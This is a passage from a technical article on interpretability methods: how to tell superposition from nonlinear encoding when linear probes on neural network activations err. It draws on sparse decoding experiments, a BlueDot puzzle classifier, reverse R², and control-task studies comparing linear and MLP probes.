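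The table shows the coefficients FISTA reaches, with η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, for a French statement in the network with French and code. The statement's activation is (0.6, 0.8).

| After round | Question | French | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the first round, "question" gets a positive coefficient only because its direction overlaps with the French direction. As the French coefficient grows, the leftover shrinks. Soon step 3 adds less to the "question" coefficient than step 4 subtracts, and the coefficient falls to exactly zero. After round 9, only the French coefficient still changes. It settles at 0.9, below the true value of 1, because of the penalty λ.

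With the true dictionary, FISTA correctly classified about 97% of held-out combinations at every size Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried, from 50 to 10,000 features. To measure recovery of all the features, they matched each coefficient to a feature and averaged the correlations. They report an average of at least 0.95 in their results section but at least 0.83 in their conclusion. By either figure, the activations contain nearly all the information about the features.

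Linear probes did worse, by an amount that depended on the setting. With up to 500 features, a linear probe got about 83% of the held-out combinations right. In a run with 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, it got 68% right. By the sum rule, the mean R² of linear probes in that run can't be much above 47/100.

At 10,000 features, the average correlation between linear readouts and true values fell below 0.1, but the readout for feature 1 still had an AUC of about 0.93 on the held-out combinations. The worked example with 100,000 features also had a low R² but good ranking.

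### Sparse decoding with learned directions

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so the useful comparison is with dictionaries learned from activations alone. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried two ways of learning them. One, which they call DL-FISTA, alternates between running FISTA with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to improve the reconstructions. The other is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary together with an encoder that estimates all the coefficients in a single pass.

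DL-FISTA worked well in small problems when it had enough data. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% accuracy on the held-out combinations, against 83% for the linear probe. In the run with 100 features, its average correlation with the true values rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 as the number of training inputs increased from 100 to 1,000. But with 10,000 features, the correlation fell to about 0.3, and linear probes predicted the label better than DL-FISTA did.

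Sparse autoencoders generally plateaued at a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5, and more training data barely helped. Keeping each autoencoder's dictionary but replacing its encoder with FISTA, to test which of the two was at fault, brought modest gains at best. Most of the learned directions were wrong. With 5,000 features, the cosine between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, and DL-FISTA was no better. Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k largest coefficients, did learn good directions in small problems, with a cosine of 0.93 at 100 features.

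This limits what sparse decoding can show about a real network. If it removes a linear probe's errors, that is good evidence of interference. A failure to remove them is only weak evidence of how the network stores the feature, because the learned dictionary may be the cause.

### From artificial activations to language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also estimate how much interference should matter in practice. For a million features with 100 active, they calculate that about 920 dimensions are enough for sparse decoding, while linear probes need about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions. Both figures come from bounds with the constants set to 1, which gives 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 and (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) = 20,000. Their simulations suggest a constant near 2 for sparse decoding, which would double the first figure. The second uses a lower bound from Garg and colleagues,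 and the constant in that bound could make the figure much larger or smaller.

The 20,000 dimensions are also a requirement for the worst-case input. With 4,096 dimensions, k/d is the same as in the earlier worked example, where a simple probe seldom erred, so having fewer than 20,000 doesn't imply that linear probes fail on ordinary text.

The researchers then used two real language models, the very small Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. They took eight text-classification datasets, on topics such as product reviews, news and programming languages, from a benchmark that builds on work by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues. For each dataset, they fitted a linear classifier to the raw activations, to the coefficients of a sparse autoencoder, and to those of DL-FISTA. The table gives mean test accuracy.

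| Model | Raw activations | Sparse autoencoder | DL-FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six, but it removed only about 4% of the linear probe's errors. On Pythia, its gain over the raw activations was about as large as the measurement uncertainty. If interference caused most of the errors and DL-FISTA had found the right directions, the gains should have been much larger. But on the artificial data, DL-FISTA often found the wrong directions when there were thousands of features, and Gemma's dictionary had 16,384. The test texts also came from the same distribution as the training texts, so the probes did not have to handle new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues claim only that the method is practical at this size and ranks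 as it did in their controlled experiments.

### Nonlinear encoding alone

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, trained a small classifier for its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The network predicts eight yes/no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a person's name. BlueDot discloses that after a particular layer, the network represents seven of the features along single directions and the eighth in some other way. Participants have to find the eighth feature and describe its geometry.

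The answer below comes from one participant's published analysis of this one small model. A fixed sentence encoder converts the text into 384 numbers, which then pass through five more layers. The activations here come from the second of these five layers and have 64 entries. That is more than enough dimensions for each of the eight features to have its own direction, so superposition of these eight features can't be forcing errors on a linear probe.

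The participant fitted two probes for each feature, a linear probe (logistic regression) and an MLP probe (a small neural network with one hidden layer). For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995, and their AUCs differed by at most 0.001. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487, about chance, and the MLP probe had 0.987.

To explain the gap, the participant worked through several hypotheses, starting with the easiest to test. The first was that "country" was a logical combination of two other features, so the network didn't need to store it separately. The participant compared the country labels with the AND, OR and exclusive OR of all 21 pairs of the other features. The best of the 63 candidates matched the labels 51.2% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

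The participant next tested whether country texts form their own cluster by assigning each activation to the class with the closer average. This was correct 49.5% of the time. The write-up concludes that country texts have no common centre, but the later steps suggest that the two classes have nearly the same centre and that country texts lie closer to it.

Activation vectors tended to be shorter for country texts, and classifying by length gave an AUC of 0.79. This suggested that distance mattered, but more along some directions than others. The participant therefore fitted a quadratic classifier, which can use squares and products of the coordinates, to the eight directions of greatest variance. Its AUC was 0.973.

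The fitted coefficients of a quadratic classifier show which directions it relies on. One direction had a weight more than three times as large as the next, and the squared projection onto that direction predicted "country" by itself with an AUC of 0.944. The participant compared this direction with the linear probe vectors for the other features. Its cosine with the "food" probe vector was 0.87, and no other cosine was above 0.4.

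To test this directly, the participant squared the output of the linear "food" probe and used the result to predict "country". The AUC was 0.976, almost as high as the MLP probe's. The sign of the projection on the food axis indicates whether the text mentions food, and its size indicates whether the text mentions a country, with a small size meaning that it does. The 1,500 texts split almost evenly among the four combinations of food and country, so the network was not relying on a tendency for the two to occur together.

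The texts must therefore fall into four groups along the food axis. In an idealised version, texts with neither feature are at −2, texts with only a country at −1, texts with both at +1 and texts with only food at +2. A linear probe ranks the country texts above one of the groups without a country and below the other, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. A well-placed threshold on this axis could still classify 75% of the texts correctly, as in the distance-from-zero example.

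In this picture, mentioning a country moves the activation by +1 if the text doesn't mention food and by −1 if it does. The truth direction reverses in the same way under negation, and adding the conjunction "country and food" to the feature list would again make the storage linear. The Boolean check couldn't have revealed that the network's code for "country" depends on food, because it compared only labels, and the two are independent as properties of texts.

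### An accurate linear probe on a mostly nonlinear activation

Low probe error can also be misleading. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) built networks in which a linear probe succeeds even though most of the activation's variance has no linear relation to the features.

Each input has two features with random values between −1 and 1. A fixed procedure turns these two values into 256 numbers by taking cosines with random frequencies and phases. A small ReLU network with random, untrained weights takes only these 256 numbers as input and outputs an activation of width d.

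With a width of about 100 or more, a linear regression on the activations of the untrained network recovered both features almost perfectly. Each entry of the activation is a random curved function of the two features. A weighted sum of enough different curves can approximate almost any smooth function, including the one that returns z₁, so a wide network can allow good linear readout without any learning. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this approximation result, in which the number of random functions needed grows in proportion to the number of features and to a measure of how complicated they are.

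They distinguish this case from a dominant linear code by running the regression backwards, predicting the activation from the features. The R² of this regression is called the reverse R², an idea taken from Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar's work comparing neural networks with brains. If the activation is x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + r, and r is uncorrelated with the features, the reverse R² is the share of the activation's total variance that comes from z₁a₁ + z₂a₂. They compare the untrained network with two versions trained to report the features through a linear readout, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives the results for d = 1,024.

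| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the two largest principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 25% |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | over 99% |

In all three networks the probe is essentially perfect. In the untrained one, about 80% of the variance is in the remainder r, which depends nonlinearly on the features. The probe is still accurate because b·r is close to zero for its weight vector b. Weight decay favours a dominant linear code, probably because a readout from a direction with little variance needs large weights, which weight decay penalises.

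But a low reverse R² does not prove nonlinear encoding. Kutluozen and colleagues give an example in which an activation stores each listed feature in its own coordinate and fills the remaining coordinates with unrelated variation. With two features and 98 other coordinates, all of equal variance, the ordinary R² is 1 and the reverse R² is 2/100. Those 98 coordinates could be linear features that the researcher forgot to list. So the reverse R² shows how much of the activation the listed features linearly account for, but not whether the rest is curvature or other features.

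The trained models they tested are image models. In one experiment, they probed Meta's DINOv3 for the positions of four people and two animals in cartoon scenes. With a carefully tuned regression, the ordinary R² was 0.91 for the pretrained model and 0.66 for the same architecture with random weights. The reverse R² was 0.19 and 0.02, respectively. Twelve position values can explain at most the variance in the twelve largest principal components, which was about 60% here, so the pretrained model's reverse R² was about a third of the maximum possible. Larger versions of DINOv3 had a higher ordinary R² and a lower reverse R² than smaller ones, as one might expect if the larger models represent more besides position.

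The measure can also rank networks misleadingly. On simple images of single shapes, an untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the pretrained one 0.09. Most of the untrained network's variance lay along very few directions, and the listed properties largely determined that variance. For some combinations of model and dataset, whether the trained or untrained network scored higher depended on how the researchers converted properties such as colour and angle into numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues say that the diagnostics apply unchanged to language models once someone specifies the features, but they didn't test any.

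### How the errors differ

| | Superposed features | "Country" classifier | Untrained random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Perfect in training, 75% on the new pair in the three-feature example | AUC at chance | Almost no error |
| Nonlinear decoding | FISTA with the true directions recovers nearly everything | The squared food projection has an AUC of 0.976 | No room for improvement |
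| Where errors fall | Inputs in which feature 1 has a new companion, more often when the companion's value is high | Depends on whether the text mentions food | No pattern to find |
| Effect of the feature on the activation | Always the same vector | Reverses when the text mentions food | Mostly curved |

In both networks where the linear probe failed, the errors depended on another feature, so finding such a dependence is not enough to diagnose interference. Refitting the probe separately for each state of the other feature doesn't distinguish interference from nonlinear encoding either. In the three-feature example, one linear probe is perfect on inputs with features 1 and 2, and another is perfect on inputs with features 1 and 3. In the "country" classifier, one linear probe should work for texts that mention food, and another, with the opposite sign, for texts that don't.

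The two cases do differ in how the activation changes when the probed feature changes and everything else stays the same. Raising feature 1 from 0 to 1 adds (2, 0), whichever other feature is active. Adding a country moves the activation one way along the food axis in a text without food and the other way in a text with food. An experimenter can estimate both shifts from averages over the four groups of texts, without fitting a probe. This is the c₁₂ measurement from the theory, and it requires the experimenter to suspect the right second feature.

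Known encodings like these are mainly useful for checking methods. A proposed test for interference isn't valid if it also gives a positive result on the "country" classifier. If the test depends on a learned dictionary, artificial data can show at what size the dictionary stops being reliable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results strongly support this kind of check, since methods that performed similarly on ordinary test data differed greatly on held-out combinations.

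These experiments can't show how common each kind of encoding is in language models. BlueDot's classifier has one nonlinear feature out of eight because its makers designed it as a puzzle. The artificial activations have random directions, no remainder and mostly unrelated features, whereas a language model can give related concepts related directions and may mix linear and nonlinear codes in the same layer. The most informative experiments also relied on the true dictionary or a complete list of active features. Even the held-out design is hard to copy, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text.

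## Comparing linear and nonlinear probes, with control tasks

When a linear probe errs on a trained language model, researchers usually start by fitting a more flexible probe to the same activations and measuring how much better it does. Interference and nonlinear encoding can both make the flexible probe do better. A more basic problem, which control tasks address, is that a flexible probe may score well because it has learned the task from its training labels, regardless of what the network stores.

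### How to measure a gap

Both probes should read the same activations, with the same labels and the same split into training and test data. Published scores often come from probes that differ in at least one of these. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) fitted a logistic regression and an MLP probe to the language model GPT-2. When the task was to label phrases by grammatical type, the MLP got 82.1% right and the logistic regression 71.3%. But the logistic regression read only the last layer, while the MLP read a trained mixture of all twelve, so some of the 10.8-point difference may come from information that the last layer no longer holds. This doesn't affect the paper's argument, which compares both probes with a third method, but it means the difference doesn't isolate the effect of using a nonlinear probe.

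The train/test split should keep related activations together. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where every token of an answer supplies one activation. Activations from one answer resemble each other, so they assigned whole questions to either training or test. If they had split by token, a probe could have matched a test activation to a question from training and output the memorised label. A flexible probe would probably gain more from this than a linear one, which would widen the gap in accuracy between them.

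Each probe also needs its own tuned penalty on large weights, because a badly tuned linear probe creates a gap out of nothing. Suppose a researcher fits a linear regression with p weights to n examples without a penalty. If the activations are roughly Gaussian, the expected squared error on new data is the error of the best possible linear probe multiplied by

1 + p/(n − p − 1)

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained linear and nonlinear probes on about 4,840 essays to predict the proficiency of the language learners who wrote them. With that many training essays, the formula gives a factor of 2.1 for activations of length 2,560 and 6.5 for activations of length 4,096. They report that the linear regression did unusually badly on their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose activations have length 4,096.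 A weak penalty would explain this, and an MLP with a good penalty would then easily outperform the linear regression even if the network stored proficiency along a single direction.

Mehrafarin and Konstas show how to avoid the problem. They rescaled each entry of the activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, so that the penalty treats all entries alike. They then tried eight penalties between 0.0001 and 1,000 and chose among them without using the test data.

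A single score for each probe still doesn't show whether the linear probe has reached its limit. To find out, the researcher refits both probes on, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the training data and plots the scores. If the linear probe is still improving at 100%, part of its error comes from scarce data. If its curve has flattened below the MLP's, the gap is probably real.

Finally, an MLP's results depend on its random initial weights, so the gap between the two probes needs to be measured over several random seeds and reported with an estimate of the spread. It also helps to give the MLP a direct linear path from input to output alongside its hidden layer. The linear probe is then a special case of the MLP, so if the MLP does worse, it must have overfitted or trained badly.

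### Control tasks for word labels

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes 2016 to 2019 as the years when probing flourished. Researchers reported that language model activations contained information about parts of speech, sentence length, semantic roles and much else. The probes were often MLPs with hundreds of hidden units, so it was hard to know how much of the result to credit to the language model rather than the probe.

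Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a task that the network cannot have learned. Their first real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags such as "singular noun" and "past-tense verb". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "the" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies so that a probe can't do better on one task merely because its labels are less evenly distributed.

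A probe can solve the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, so it can do no better than chance on words missing from the training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences of newspaper text, using activations from the first recurrent layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The last two rows of the table show probes that they restricted after seeing how much the full-sized probes memorised. One is a linear probe with a rank-10 weight matrix, and the other is an MLP with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000.

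| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The MLP gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 on random ones. Its capacity to memorise could easily account for the small gain on real tags. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags is also high, at 71.2%. ELMo's first layer evidently makes it easy to tell words apart, and common words make up much of any text.

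Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, but it barely changed the MLP's selectivity for tagging. Smaller hidden layers, a well-chosen penalty on large weights, and training on fewer sentences all improved selectivity. Training on fewer sentences presumably helped because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a grammatical rule than to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags.

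Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the two kinds of probe. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but worse at singular names that end in s, such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", which it often tagged as plural. They suspect that the MLP separately picked up signs that a word is plural and signs that it is a name, and combined them. If so, the nonlinear probe computed a conjunction that the network may never have represented. The two probes can therefore differ in accuracy even when the network stores the component features linearly and interference is negligible, because the label depends on a combination of features that only the nonlinear probe can compute.

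### A task with a real gap

The second task was to find each word's grammatical head, the word on which it depends. In "rental equipment", the head of "rental" is "equipment". The probe scores every word in the sentence as a possible head and picks the one with the highest score. The simplest probe is bilinear, meaning it multiplies entries of one word's activation by entries of the other's and takes a weighted sum of the products, so it is linear in each activation separately. The MLPs receive the two activations joined end to end.

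For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Each cell below gives accuracy on the real task, then on the control task.

| Probe | Default settings | With dropout | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 | 90.4 / 73.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 | 93.8 / 93.1 | 90.5 / 84.3 |
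| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 | 94.7 / 93.5 | 92.8 / 89.8 |

With default settings, the smaller MLP gains 3.3 points over the bilinear probe on the real task and 10.6 on the control task, where it is slightly more accurate than on the real task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some of ELMo's information about sentence structure is unavailable to a bilinear probe. Their table only partly supports this, because once they chose settings for selectivity, the bilinear probe overtook the smaller MLP, and the larger MLP's lead shrank from 4.9 points to 1.8. On the same activations, the gap between the MLP and the bilinear probe ranges from −0.5 to 4.9 points, depending on the settings and the MLP.

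They report two scores for the bilinear probe with default settings, 89.0% in one comparison and 89.7% in another, and don't explain the difference. This discrepancy is a reason not to interpret gaps of less than a point without repeated runs.

That second comparison includes a recurrent layer with random weights, which Hewitt and Liang placed on top of ELMo's word embeddings. The gaps between the probes are largest on this layer. On head-finding, the MLP beat the bilinear probe by 6.6 points on the untrained layer, 2.8 on ELMo's first layer and 5.0 on its second. On tagging, the gaps on those layers were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4 points. The untrained layer cannot have learned a nonlinear code for grammar, and its selectivity was the lowest throughout, so the MLP was probably exploiting word identity, which is especially easy to read there. A researcher who sees a gap in a trained network should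 check whether the same architecture with random weights has one too.

### Gaps in more recent language models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the comparison on 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At every layer, they trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary entry that forms like "walk" and "walked" share. For the control task, they gave each distinct word form a random label.

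Their "linear separability gap" is the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's. Rearranging the terms gives

gap = (MLP real − linear real) − (MLP control − linear control)

so it measures how much more the MLP helps with real labels than with random ones. This gap was mostly negative or near zero, across languages and depths. They conclude that extra probe capacity tends to capture spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure.

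That summary combines several different situations, which the separate accuracies show more clearly. The table gives results from halfway through each model for six combinations of model and task. Each control accuracy is calculated by subtracting the published selectivity from the matching task accuracy.

| Model and task | Linear, real | Linear, control | MLP, real | MLP, control | Selectivity gap |
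|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, English inflection | 0.977 | 0.421 | 0.983 | 0.567 | −0.140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English inflection | 0.974 | 0.492 | 0.977 | 0.563 | −0.068 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, English inflection | 0.959 | 0.370 | 0.956 | 0.309 | +0.058 |
| BERT Base, English lexeme | 0.665 | 0.531 | 0.808 | 0.739 | −0.065 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, English lexeme | 0.610 | 0.493 | 0.901 | 0.805 | −0.021 |
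| Goldfish Turkish, Turkish lexeme | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.459 | 0.317 | +0.068 |

For inflection, both probes are nearly perfect, and the difference in their selectivity comes almost entirely from the control task. These models seem to store inflection accessibly enough that there is little probe error to diagnose. Most of the errors are on rare forms, where the MLP sometimes does clearly better. Averaged over the layers of BERT Base, the linear probe recognised 76% of superlatives and the MLP 94%. But the test set had only 52 superlatives, so the difference is about nine words, and for Pythia 6.9B the MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe.

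The linear probe's training method may explain much of its poor performance on rare forms. Li and Subramani fitted it by least squares to labels of 0 and 1 and chose the class with the highest output, whereas they trained the MLP as a classifier. In an unpenalised least-squares fit, the average output on positive examples exceeds the average on negative examples by R². Interference greatly lowers a rare feature's R², even when the probe still ranks texts well. The output for "superlative" is then small even on superlatives, so a more common class can easily have a higher one. A linear classifier such as logistic regression might close some of the gap with the MLP.

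For lexemes, by contrast, the MLP beats the linear probe by 29 points in the middle of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The selectivity gap is still about zero, because the MLP also gains 31 points on the random labels. Li and Subramani read such cases as memorisation. But a probe has to recognise the word form to name its lexeme, and the control task requires the same skill, so subtracting the control accuracy removes much of what the probe is meant to measure. The result shows that the MLP's advantage isn't specific to lexemes, but the middle layers may still store word identity in a way that a linear probe reads badly, because of either interference or nonlinear encoding.

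Li and Subramani point out that Turkish was an exception, with a positive gap for several models, especially for lexemes. They suggest that the MLP found extra signal there, but their table of Turkish results points to another explanation. For every model and depth listed, the MLP was less accurate on Turkish lexemes than the linear probe, by 51 points in the Goldfish model. The gap was positive because the linear probe did almost as well on random labels as on real ones, which left it with hardly any selectivity. (Their text describes a much steeper fall in linear accuracy across the layers than this table does, so the Turkish figures should be treated with some caution.) The gap was also positive for English inflection in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the MLP was slightly less accurate on the real task but memorised less.

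An MLP can do worse than a linear probe because of its size. For activations with d entries and c classes, the linear probe has d × c weights, while an MLP with 64 hidden units, the size they used throughout, has 64 × (d + c). For Qwen2.5 1.5B, d is 1,536. With the 8 English inflection classes, the MLP has eight times as many weights as the linear probe and is the more flexible of the two. If there were 1,000 lexemes, it would have about a tenth as many weights and would have to pass all its information through 64 numbers, so it would no longer be the more flexible probe.

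Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested whether more flexible probes do better on new kinds of text. They trained three types of linear probe and two types of MLP on embeddings from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, using essays from nine collections in seven languages. They measured agreement with human ratings by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average over all probes was 0.587 on test essays from the same mixture of collections as the training essays. When they left a whole collection out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 0.379, just 0.043 above a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length. Every probe type did worse on the unseen collections. They got the best score there with an MLP on the largest Qwen model, but they consider the ranking of models on unseen collections too unstable to trust.

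The collections differ in topic, language and rating method, and the probes seem to have learned these differences. A gap measured on data from the training collections could arise because the MLP uses these differences better than the linear probe does, so the gap is also worth measuring on a held-out source.

### Objections to control tasks

The argument for control tasks assumes that only the probe can learn random labels. Li and colleagues found evidence against this with a method that uses no separate probe. They placed a trained prefix, equivalent to 200 extra tokens, before the text and had GPT-2 predict the tag as its next token. This reached 94.28% accuracy on real tags, slightly better than the MLP. On randomly assigned tags it reached 74.48%, against 69.58% for the MLP and 48.75% for the logistic regression, so prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods.

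They then gave GPT-2 random weights. A method that only extracts what the network learned in training should fail on this version, and prompting did. Its accuracy on real tags fell to 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% a probe gets by always answering with the most common tag, while the MLP still reached 47.89%. By this criterion, prompting learned the least on its own, the opposite of what the control task had indicated. On the control task, prompting's accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% and the MLP's from 69.58% to 45.71%, so control accuracy evidently depends on the network as well as the probe.

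Hewitt and Liang could accept most of this. They had already used control tasks to compare ELMo's layers, and they attributed the differences to how easily a probe can identify words in each layer. The objection is also weaker when both probes read the same activations, since a difference in control accuracy then reflects the probes. But it still applies if a layer stores word identity in a form that only the MLP can read well. The MLP will then do better on the control task because of how the network encodes words, as may have happened with the lexemes.

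A second objection comes from information theory. Li and Subramani cite Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, who in 2020 treated probing as a way to estimate how much information the activations contain about a property. On that view, the most accurate probe is best because it gives the tightest lower bound on the information, and there is no reason to prefer a weak probe. It also makes little sense to ask whether a probe "extracts" a property or "learns" it. The activation is a function of the text, so it can't contain more information about the property than the text does, and a good enough probe on the text itself would do at least as well.

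The information-theoretic view is right about the amount of information, but the gap between linear and nonlinear probes depends on how that information is encoded. Suppose an activation has two entries, where the first is +1 for questions and −1 for other texts, and the second is an unrelated feature that is +1 or −1 equally often. A linear probe can then identify questions perfectly. Now replace the first entry with the product of the two. Multiplying by the second entry again recovers the original, so no information is lost, but every linear probe for "question" now has an AUC of 0.5. In the earlier division of a probe's error, the information-theoretic view concerns G, the error of the best possible decoder, whereas the gap estimates L − G, the extra error of the best linear probe.

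In the same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a different measure, minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides train a probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label takes few bits to send if the probe confidently predicts it, and many if the probe confidently predicts a different one.

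As an invented example, take 1,000 balanced yes/no labels in four blocks.

| Block | Linear probe, bits per label | MLP, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Labels 101–200 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Labels 201–400 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Labels 401–1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Total | 440 bits | 470 bits |

The MLP eventually predicts best but needs more labels, so its total codelength is higher. A random control task has a long codelength with either probe, because neither can do better than guessing on each new word. The total summarises a learning curve in one number, which makes it less sensitive than final accuracy to a probe's capacity to memorise. The curve itself is more useful for diagnosing errors, because totals of 440 for the linear probe and 470 for the MLP don't show that the MLP overtook the linear probe.

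### Controls that keep the structure of the data

A control task that gives each word a random label suits properties of words. For other properties, a probe can use different shortcuts, and the control task has to allow those shortcuts too. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, the shortcut was position. For each token of a model's step-by-step reasoning, they copied the activation into a run in which the same model had to answer the question immediately. The label was "yes" if the model then answered correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning were labeled "yes" more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by inferring the position and predicting the usual success rate there.

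They built two control tasks based on this. In the first, all activations at a given position share one random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. In the second, they shuffled the real labels at each position among the questions, so every position keeps its true success rate but the labels no longer depend on anything else about the activation. The table shows mean AUC over 25 reasoning tasks.

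| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position explains only a small part of the real score. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, although for Qwen's judgements about causes it was only 0.042, and the real AUC there was close to chance. Mehrafarin and Konstas used only linear probes, but anyone could fit an MLP to the same labels and compare the gap between the linear probe and the MLP across the three sets.

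The shuffled design can control for any shortcut that a researcher identifies, but not for others. In the essay data, 775 of the 806 Italian essays belong to two proficiency levels, so a probe can roughly predict an essay's rating by recognising Italian. Shuffling the ratings within each collection would show how much of the 0.587 comes from recognising the collection.

### Why a selective gap remains ambiguous

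If the MLP beats a well-tuned linear probe on held-out sources, the learning curves are flat, and neither probe can fit the shuffled labels, then memorisation is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Interference and nonlinear encoding both remain possible.

In the two-dimensional network with "question", "in French" and "contains code", interference alone produces a gap of 12.5 percentage points between the probes. In a network that reverses its truth direction in negated statements and stores negation along a separate direction, nonlinear encoding produces a gap of 25 points. In both networks, probes trained on random labels would score at chance on new texts, so both gaps are fully selective. A control task changes only the labels, so it can't show how the network arranged the activations.

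A zero gap between the MLP and the linear probe is also hard to interpret. A small MLP trained on a few thousand examples may be unable to remove interference or find a nonlinear code, in which case it will tie with the linear probe whichever explanation is true. In the Turkish results, a standard MLP missed half the lexemes that a linear probe named correctly from the same activations.

A researcher can test whether an MLP probe would detect a nonlinear code by planting one in real activations. They assign each activation a random yes/no label and choose a feature that the linear probe detects well, such as whether a word is plural. They then add a small fixed vector to the activation if the label is "yes" and the word is singular, or if the label is "no" and the word is plural, and subtract it otherwise. If the MLP can't recover the random label from the usual number of examples, its failure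 to beat the linear probe on real labels is only weak evidence against a nonlinear code. If it recovers the label easily, the lack of a gap between the two probes on real labels is at least evidence against codes of that kind and strength.

### Narrower nonlinear probes

When an MLP probe outperforms a linear probe, the result doesn't show which structure in the activations the MLP used. A probe that can make only one kind of correction is more informative, because its success is evidence for a particular structure.

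The most restricted nonlinear probe keeps the linear probe's weights and passes its output through a fitted non-decreasing function, such as a ReLU. If this closes a gap in R² between the linear probe and a more flexible one, the gap came from the scale of the output.

A quadratic probe adds squares and products of the activation's entries to the weighted sum. It can read a label that the network encodes as distance from zero, or one whose direction reverses depending on another linearly stored feature. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 entries has 8.4 million squares and products, so in practice a researcher first reduces the activation to a few directions. Eight directions give only 36 squares and products, so the researcher can inspect each weight. The participant in BlueDot's puzzle traced "country" to the food axis this way.

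But quadratic probes can also remove interference. When a one-dimensional network stores two features in opposite directions, so that x = z₁ − z₂, the formula (x² + x)/2 returns 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0 or −1. It therefore recovers z₁ as well as a ReLU does, even though both features are stored linearly. A quadratic probe's success suggests nonlinear encoding only after the researcher has checked which products the probe relies on.

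A researcher who suspects a particular second feature and has labels for it can make a sharper comparison with two probes. The first probe receives the activation plus the second feature's label as one extra entry. It can add or subtract a fixed amount when that feature is active, which is the correction needed for interference. The second probe also receives the label multiplied by every entry of the activation, so its weights can change when the feature is active, which is necessary if the direction reverses. The table gives the best possible accuracy of each probe on the two small networks, with "in French" and negation as the second features.

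| Probe | "Question", with interference from French and code | Truth, with a direction that reverses under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.5% | 75% |
| Linear, plus the second feature's label | 100% | 75% |
| Linear, plus the label and its products with the activation | 100% | 100% |
| Quadratic, activation only | 87.5% | 100% |

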